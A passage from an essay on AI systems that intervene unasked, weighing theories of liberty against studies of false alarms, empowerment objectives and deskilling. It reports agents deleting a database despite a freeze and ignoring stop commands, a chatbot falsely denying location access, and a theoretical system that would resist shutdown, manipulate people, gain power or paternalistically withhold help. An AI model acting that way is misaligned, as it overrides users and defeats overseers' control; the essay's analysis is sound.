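None of this helps if the system ignores Mara. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. Another agent began deleting someone's emails in bulk and carried on after repeated commands to stop. These cases come from public reports, so they don't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that limits should be enforced outside the agent. If Mara's bank rejects any instruction from the system to move more than £50, the limit holds even if the system tries to exceed it. Her off switch should likewise cut off the system's access at the bank, rather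 than only send the system a command to stop.

Republicans would prefer a lock of this kind to a promise. But the lock has to be selective, so that people can block one behaviour and keep the rest. Mara, for example, might want the ambulance alarm without the payment hold. Some products let users remove an unwanted behaviour only by giving up a whole feature. Wang and colleagues argue that people need controls between full delegation and doing everything themselves.

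### One question before the ambulance

When emergencies are rare, even an accurate system intervenes mostly by mistake. Suppose it monitors a million people for a day, and 100 of them are in real danger. If it detects 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If it then acts on every alarm without asking, only about 9% of its interventions are warranted.

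Now suppose the system first asks each person it has flagged whether they are all right, and waits a minute for a reply. Of the 1,000 who are safe, 950 say they are fine and 50 don't reply because they are asleep or in the shower. Of the 99 in danger, four say they are fine because they are confused or embarrassed, and the other 95 ask for help or don't reply. The system then sends an ambulance to everyone who hasn't said they are fine.

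| | Acting without asking | Asking one question first |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances for people in danger | 99 | 95 |
| Ambulances for people who are safe | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Share of ambulances that are warranted | 9% | 66% |
| People in danger who get no ambulance | 1 | 5 |

The question prevents about 950 needless call-outs, but four more people in danger get no ambulance, and the other 95 wait a minute longer. In a country of 50 million people, the question would cut unnecessary ambulances from about 50,000 a day to 2,500, but the system would miss 200 more people in danger each day. Designers could reduce the number missed by treating a slurred or odd reply as a reason to phone the person, and by skipping the question when a pulse has stopped.

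A better detector could achieve some of the same benefit, but the rate of false alarms would have to fall about tenfold, to 0.01%, for half of the interventions to be warranted without asking anyone. Adding the question is probably easier, and it isn't much of a burden, since the average person would hear it about once every two and a half years. If the system monitored thirty kinds of danger with similar detectors, the average person would hear a question about once a month.

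If the system asks before sending an ambulance, someone who replies "yes, send somebody" has requested it, and someone who clearly understands the situation and says no has refused it. Only people who don't reply receive unrequested help. When the system flags a payment as possibly fraudulent, the person paying is nearly always awake and able to reply, so there is little excuse for cancelling the payment without asking.

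### Seeing only what people share

The system had to watch 999,900 other people to find the 100 in danger. It could instead watch only people who choose to share their pulse. Suppose 50,000 of the million have a diagnosed heart condition and decide to share, and 80 of the day's 100 emergencies happen among them. The same detector would produce about 79 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about 61% of its alarms would be warranted before it asked anyone a question.

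A system that watches only the people who share their data misses the 20 emergencies among everyone else, nearly all of which it would have detected by watching the whole population. But it leaves 950,000 people unwatched and raises about 950 fewer false alarms. This works well because the people who share are the ones at greatest risk. If a random half of the population shared their data, the system would miss half the emergencies, and still only 9% of its alarms would be real.

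Limits on monitoring fit the republican view because information makes interference easier. If the system can't see Mara's purchases, it can't use the boots she bought against her. The consent view also supports these limits, provided that she freely chooses what to share. If her insurer charged her twice as much for keeping her pulse private, she might share it only because she couldn't afford not to. Some people who need help may be unable to ask for it, such as a man whose partner controls his phone.

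These limits fail if a system sees or remembers more than people think. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, and then named the nearest McDonald's. In another case, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 collections of code after their owners made them private. If Mara stops sharing her messages in March, her system might still act on what it learned from them in February. A limit therefore has to cover stored copies and the conclusions a system has drawn from them. Someone independent of the company also has to be able to check that the limit works.

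Mara also can't consent for other people. Her messages include her sister's replies, and her sister may never have agreed to let an AI system read them.

### Training assistants to keep options open

An assistant might need to know less about Mara if its goal were to keep many outcomes within her reach, whatever she happened to want. Researchers call this empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure it as

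*E* = *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

*s* is the current situation, *A* is the person's next few actions, and *S*′ is the situation that results. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Mara is equally likely to take any of four paths and each leads somewhere different, her empowerment is 2 bits, because her choice determines which of four places she reaches. If all four paths lead to the same car park, her empowerment is zero.

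Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to an assistant that suggests code. The researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of an existing program was, then trained the assistant to write the longest sufficiently predictable stretch and stop. The assistant would write the routine parts and leave the programmer to decide what came next.

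In a study of 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than a standard one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the standard assistant, whose suggestions were nearly twice as long on average. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the standard assistant's. The experiments covered only competitive programming problems, which are much more clearly defined than most problems in people's lives.

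Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could take predictable actions automatically. Such an assistant could fill in a person's address on a benefit form and stop at the question about their medical history. But predicting a choice doesn't always entitle the system to make it. If someone goes hiking almost every Saturday, the decision to book the train is still theirs. The programmers in the study could reject any suggestion, whereas an agent that acted automatically would be relying on a prediction that the person would consent.

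Heitzig and Potham instead count the goals that a person could achieve. Their measure of one person's power, with the setting they prefer, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

Here *I* is individual power, and *C* is the person's chance of achieving a particular goal, reduced the longer the goal takes. The formula squares *C* for each possible goal, adds up the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum to give power in bits. If Mara is certain to achieve any one of four goals she might choose, the sum is 4 and she has 2 bits of power. If she has eight possible goals but only a 50% chance of achieving whichever she picks, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and she has 1 bit. She has less power in the second case, despite having more options, because she can't rely on them.

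The full objective combines everyone's power over time and gives most weight to the people with the least power. At one setting, if eight people have two sure options each, no gain to seven of them could make up for reducing the eighth to a single option. The system needs a general model of how people behave when they have a given goal, but it doesn't need to know Mara's own goals. Heitzig and Potham show that in simple models the system would sometimes ask for confirmation, and would make binding commitments about its own behaviour because people can plan better around a predictable system.

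They also identify several ways in which the objective could go wrong:

- **Resisting shutdown:** the system would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of their model it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help.
- **Manipulation:** it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more.
- **Gaining power:** it might become more powerful faster than the people it was helping.

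The objective could also lead to paternalism. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they most probably won't. It might therefore withhold a map from Mara because a fatal fall would end all her future options. Its caution would depend partly on how much weight its designers chose to give the distant future.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making people less dependent on the system by having it plan as though it might one day start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to leave Mara able to manage without it. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach, which so far rests on theory and toy models.

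Helping one person can take options away from someone else. Yang and colleagues tested this on a small simulated grid where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued his own goals. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment when the assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment than when it acted at random. In some layouts, the trained assistant left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did nothing for the user.

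An assistant that tried to work out the user's goal did worse. When it could also freeze the bystander in place, it reduced his empowerment in 96% of layouts. The researchers then trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of both people. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed him and made no significant difference in the rest of those layouts, but the user achieved fewer goals. Mara's assistant could also limit other people's options if it reserved three mountain huts to keep her weekend open and left other hikers with nowhere to sleep.

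Objectives that preserve people's options fit most naturally with pure negative liberty, since they measure what people are able to do. They don't satisfy republican theories of liberty on their own, because a trained goal is another internal limit, like the kindly master's good character, and the company could train the system differently next month.

### Who checks the people?

A state must enforce the external checks on an AI rescuer, such as competition law and a bank's duty to refuse the AI's instructions. Republican theorists think that citizens must be able to control the state by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. Simpson argues that this requirement makes republican freedom impossible, because people strong enough to check a ruler are also strong enough to dominate any individual.

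Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, but not one alone. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse out of kindness, the slave clearly depends on their kindness. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated if all three are kind, because the only difference is that two masters would have to change their minds instead of one. Pettit denies that goodwill is enough to make someone free, however unlikely it is to fail. Simpson argues that, by that reasoning, everyone is dominated by any group that could join together to overpower them, including their fellow citizens.

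Pettit could reply that people who haven't agreed on anything have no power as a group. But Simpson points out that Pettit's theory needs citizens to have group power over the government before any revolt begins. He compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who have the power to save a swimmer by forming a chain, even before anyone has linked arms. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit wanted to avoid.

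Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group has power over someone only if it is ready to act. Suppose two strangers would each like to attack a woman who jogs through the park. They can't attack her together unless each knows that the other is willing and both can see how to do it. In a healthy society, either of them would take a risk by raising the subject. Lovett and Pettit contrast these strangers with white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, who dominated a Black customer even if they let him drink his coffee, because they all knew that the others would help throw him out.

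Citizens can be ready to resist a government without being ready to attack an individual. In a robust democracy, people know that others will support a protest against abuses of power, and civic groups can organise it. The same people would probably oppose someone who tried to raise a mob against Mara.

This reply explains why Mara need not fear every pair of strangers, but it is less reassuring when people could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit concede that a slave with three masters might have good reason to fear them, but deny that the masters dominate him until they are able to act together. Simpson would say that until then, only their goodwill protects him. His rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019), continues the debate.

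Copies of one AI system could meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions far more easily than strangers in a park could. They have the same training, and if they can communicate, they could agree on a plan in seconds. A thousand assistants running on the same model might therefore resemble the customers in the café, even if each one alone could do little to Mara.

AI assistants could also make it easier for people to act together. They might help customers organise a boycott of Mara's provider, which would give her some protection against the company, but they could just as easily help her neighbours find out who else wanted her to leave the building. On Lovett and Pettit's account, her safety would then depend on laws and norms that made people afraid or unwilling to join an effort to force her out. Simpson would add that those norms are only as strong as the neighbours' commitment to them.

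## What unrequested help does to the people who receive it

Even if nobody misuses an AI rescuer, its help could harm the people who receive it. Critics often conflate the claims that constant help feels bad, erodes skill, and reduces freedom. Evidence for one of these claims needn't support the others, because someone could enjoy help that leaves them unable to plan a route, or resent help that reduces neither their skill nor their freedom.

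### Help that feels like a judgment

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked full-time US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In the first of two experiments, with 761 participants, help came either from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor. Some participants imagined asking for the help, while others imagined a message popping up that began "Hey, let me help you with this." They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", to measure how much the help threatened their view of themselves.

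Participants found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for. For the colleague, the average threat score rose from 1.83 to 2.83, or about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). For ChatGPT, it rose only from 2.37 to 2.70, or about 0.24 standard deviations. One reason for the smaller rise is that participants already found ChatGPT's help more threatening than the colleague's when they had asked for it. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people expect to return the favour, and that this doesn't apply to AI.

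The second experiment, with 571 participants, used an imaginary assistant for making slides. In one version it waited for a request, in another it offered help and asked whether to proceed, and in a third it announced that it had already written a draft. The average threat score was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. On the consent view, the offer and the draft are very different, because only the offer leaves the decision to the worker. Participants' sense of threat didn't reflect that difference, so such feelings are a poor guide to whether help has overridden someone's judgment.

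In both experiments, participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, expected less from it, and thought they were less likely to use it again. Harari and Amir varied the kind of help but measured the threat rather than varying it, so another factor, such as a general dislike of AI, could explain part of this link. The participants also read about imaginary help and reported what they would do. A presentation, unlike a cardiac arrest, invites other people to judge one's competence, so the results are more relevant to a system that offers to redo Mara's budget than to one that calls her an ambulance.

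People may find it harder to accept initiative from a more competent AI, and an AI rescuer would have both initiative and competence. In *The New Social Image* (2026), an experiment on AI in the workplace, participants reported lower job satisfaction when the AI took more initiative, but only when it was also highly competent.

People react very differently to unrequested help. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a writer who felt that unrequested ideas had "invaded" their territory but appreciated unrequested help with phrasing. Other writers welcomed the ideas. The researchers propose that unrequested suggestions may be easier to reject because the writer hasn't spent effort asking for them, but they leave this for others to test.

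People may also mind unrequested help less if they set the terms beforehand. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), some participants requested help when they wanted it, and others received it automatically according to their own settings. The two groups performed similarly, but the group with automatic help had more positive attitudes towards the AI and didn't report a loss of agency. This somewhat supports letting Mara decide in advance when her system may step in.

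### Older research on receiving help

The psychologists Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna (1982) argued in *Recipient Reactions to Aid* that help can convey care but can also suggest that the recipient is inferior or dependent. When help threatens self-esteem more than it supports it, people tend to feel worse and think less of the helper, but they also try harder to manage alone. When help feels supportive, they may be happy to keep relying on it, so pleasant help may preserve their independence less well than unpleasant help.

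Arie Nadler later distinguished two kinds of help, as *Teach Me Fishing or Give Me the Fish* explains. Autonomous help gives people the tools and knowledge to solve a problem themselves, while dependent help gives them a finished solution or takes the problem over. Research in workplaces has mostly found that autonomous help has better effects. But someone who has collapsed on a trail wants dependent help, and Mara may reasonably prefer having her tax return finished to learning how to do it.

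The kind of help also affects what people think of the helper. *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help* reports an experiment in which 120 participants read about a foreign country giving aid to China. They rated the donor 1.18 standard deviations warmer and 0.64 standard deviations more competent when its aid promoted independence. Helpers may still have reasons to keep people dependent. According to *Status Threat or Grateful Reciprocity?*, workers who feel their status is threatened can help a colleague in a way that makes them look competent and keeps the colleague reliant on them. A company that sells subscriptions has a commercial reason to keep its customers reliant.

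### Help that people don't notice

*Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler, 2000) studied 68 couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination. Both partners kept daily diaries of the support they gave or received. Examinees tended to feel worse when they noticed that they were receiving support. They did best when their partner reported giving support and they reported receiving none.

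The diaries leave some doubt about cause, since people may give more visible support to a partner who is already struggling. *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress* (Bolger and Amarel, 2007) therefore used experiments in which women students expected to give a speech. Another student, secretly working with the researchers, gave support either openly or without singling the speaker out as needing it. Only the less visible support reduced distress. Open support seemed to imply that the speaker couldn't cope.

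Unnoticed help is comfortable because it spares people the implication that they need help, and the sense of owing something in return. But they can't refuse help they don't know about. If Mara's AI system quietly postpones a bill so that she doesn't go overdrawn, she avoids an awkward conversation about money, but she also can't object, or correct the system if it has misread her account. She may even conclude that she is managing well and cancel the service that has been keeping her solvent.

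Help can have this advantage without being secret. In the bar examination study, unnoticed support included acts that the examinee saw but didn't think of as support. Mara's system could put the bus times next to her trail map without remarking that she looks tired. If she can't see the help at all, the system could get her permission in advance and keep a record for her to read when she likes. Reading the record would take away some of the comfort, because it would remind her how much help she was getting.

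### Whether people do worse without the help

Several recent trials gave people an AI assistant and then took it away. The largest set, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), comprised three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?" After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone.

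In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published the average scores.

| Trial | People analysed | Unaided score after AI help | Score of people who never had AI | Gap in standard deviations |
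|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |

The second fractions experiment gives a better estimate than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The second screened participants with a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank by more than half.

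Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, the skip rate was 20% after AI help and 11% without it. In the reading experiment, the rates were 8% and 1%. In the second fractions experiment, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since participants lost nothing by skipping, some may simply have lost interest once they no longer had the AI's help.

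How people used the AI seems to affect how well they did afterwards. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who never had AI. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on their approach, while those who left more of the thinking to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. But participants chose their own approach, so people who were keener to learn may have asked for hints more often.

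Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help avoid this problem. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse after losing access than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards to protect learning largely removed the harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two hint groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

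None of this shows that people permanently lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) gives the same caution about both trials and cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it, with no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

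Studies over longer periods are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. One possible explanation is that strong programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. The records also don't show whether people turned to AI because they were already losing interest.

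### What happened to doctors' skills

The best evidence about established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Once the doctor switches it on, it does this without being asked, so it resembles an AI rescuer more closely than a chatbot does.

In a Polish study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in who came to the clinics could explain part of the fall.

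Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding one were almost the same before and after. For experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, and neither change was significant.

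Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. But for the experienced doctors, their margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A system that is always present is also more like the Polish clinics than the Norwegian ones, because Mara would have to manage without it only during an outage or when her phone was dead.

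### Asking an AI what to do

*Who's in Charge?* examines how people hand decisions over to AI, which is different from losing a skill. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used Claude to rate how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

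Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some people asked the AI to write every message they sent to a romantic partner, word for word. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. In 0.018% of conversations, the user showed signs of having acted on the AI's advice against their own values. Some said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent.

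In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, people gave more thumbs-up than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. They gave fewer when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. Satisfaction at the time is therefore weak evidence that help has served someone well. The study covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it usually can't show what people did next. Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, so banning unrequested help wouldn't help them.

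*HumanAgencyBench* tests whether AI models discourage people from handing over big decisions. It includes 500 simulated requests in which a user asks a model to decide something for them, such as whether to quit their job, and says they will act on the answer. Across 25 models, the average score for leaving the decision to the user was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, and xAI's averaged 17.8%. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

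Such a reply may not undermine anyone's agency, since friends and doctors make recommendations too. Another AI model scored the replies, and it agreed with the average human rating better than individual human raters did, which suggests that people disagree about what supports agency. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, since behaviour had already changed sharply between versions. When users sought a close personal or professional relationship with the AI, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping their distance, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

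### When a lost skill costs someone her freedom

Few of these studies measure freedom in any of the senses that the four positions use. Under Pettit's eyeball test, Mara's freedom doesn't depend on whether an offer of help makes her feel threatened or comfortable. Losing a skill doesn't establish that someone is unfree either. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't classify someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values. It would classify her as disempowered if she lost the ability to judge for herself whether a partner treats her well.

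Republicans have a further reason to care about skill. If Mara has forgotten how to manage her debts, cancelling the service becomes harder, and the company can impose worse terms before she would leave. The trials of unaided performance suggest how hard leaving might be. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. Mara might therefore discover how much she depended on the system only after she had cancelled it. But no trial measured whether a provider could take advantage of her dependence. That would also depend on whether she could turn to a rival service or a sister who is good with money.

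The evidence about people ceding their judgment is the most relevant to the consent view. But someone who asks for advice and follows it may be using her own judgment about whom to trust. It would be different if a system had talked her out of trusting herself, and a single conversation rarely shows which has happened.

### Support that people can count on

The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that regular payments without conditions don't make people work much less. This counts against the idea that constant help makes people passive. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (Banerjee et al., 2023) compared 295 villages, in some of which adults received about $0.75 a day. After two years, these adults weren't working less overall, though many had moved from wage labour to self-employment. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560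 a month in 2017 and 2018, and kept it if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, but changes to unemployment benefits that year make the cause uncertain.

In an American trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The group with the larger payment worked one to two hours less per week on average than the other group. This doesn't show a loss of freedom, because someone who can afford to turn down a night shift has gained an option.

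Dependable support can also encourage people to take risks. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) studied a French reform that protected unemployed people's benefits if they started a business. Many more people started one, and the new firms survived and grew about as well as earlier ones had. Similarly, Mara might hike alone more often if she knew her watch would call for help.

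Unlike cash and insurance, an AI rescuer could withhold help when it disapproves of a person's choices. The French founders chose their own businesses, and nobody stopped their benefits because the plan looked foolish. But if Mara's system monitored her heart only on routes it approved, she might hike less than she would with no system.
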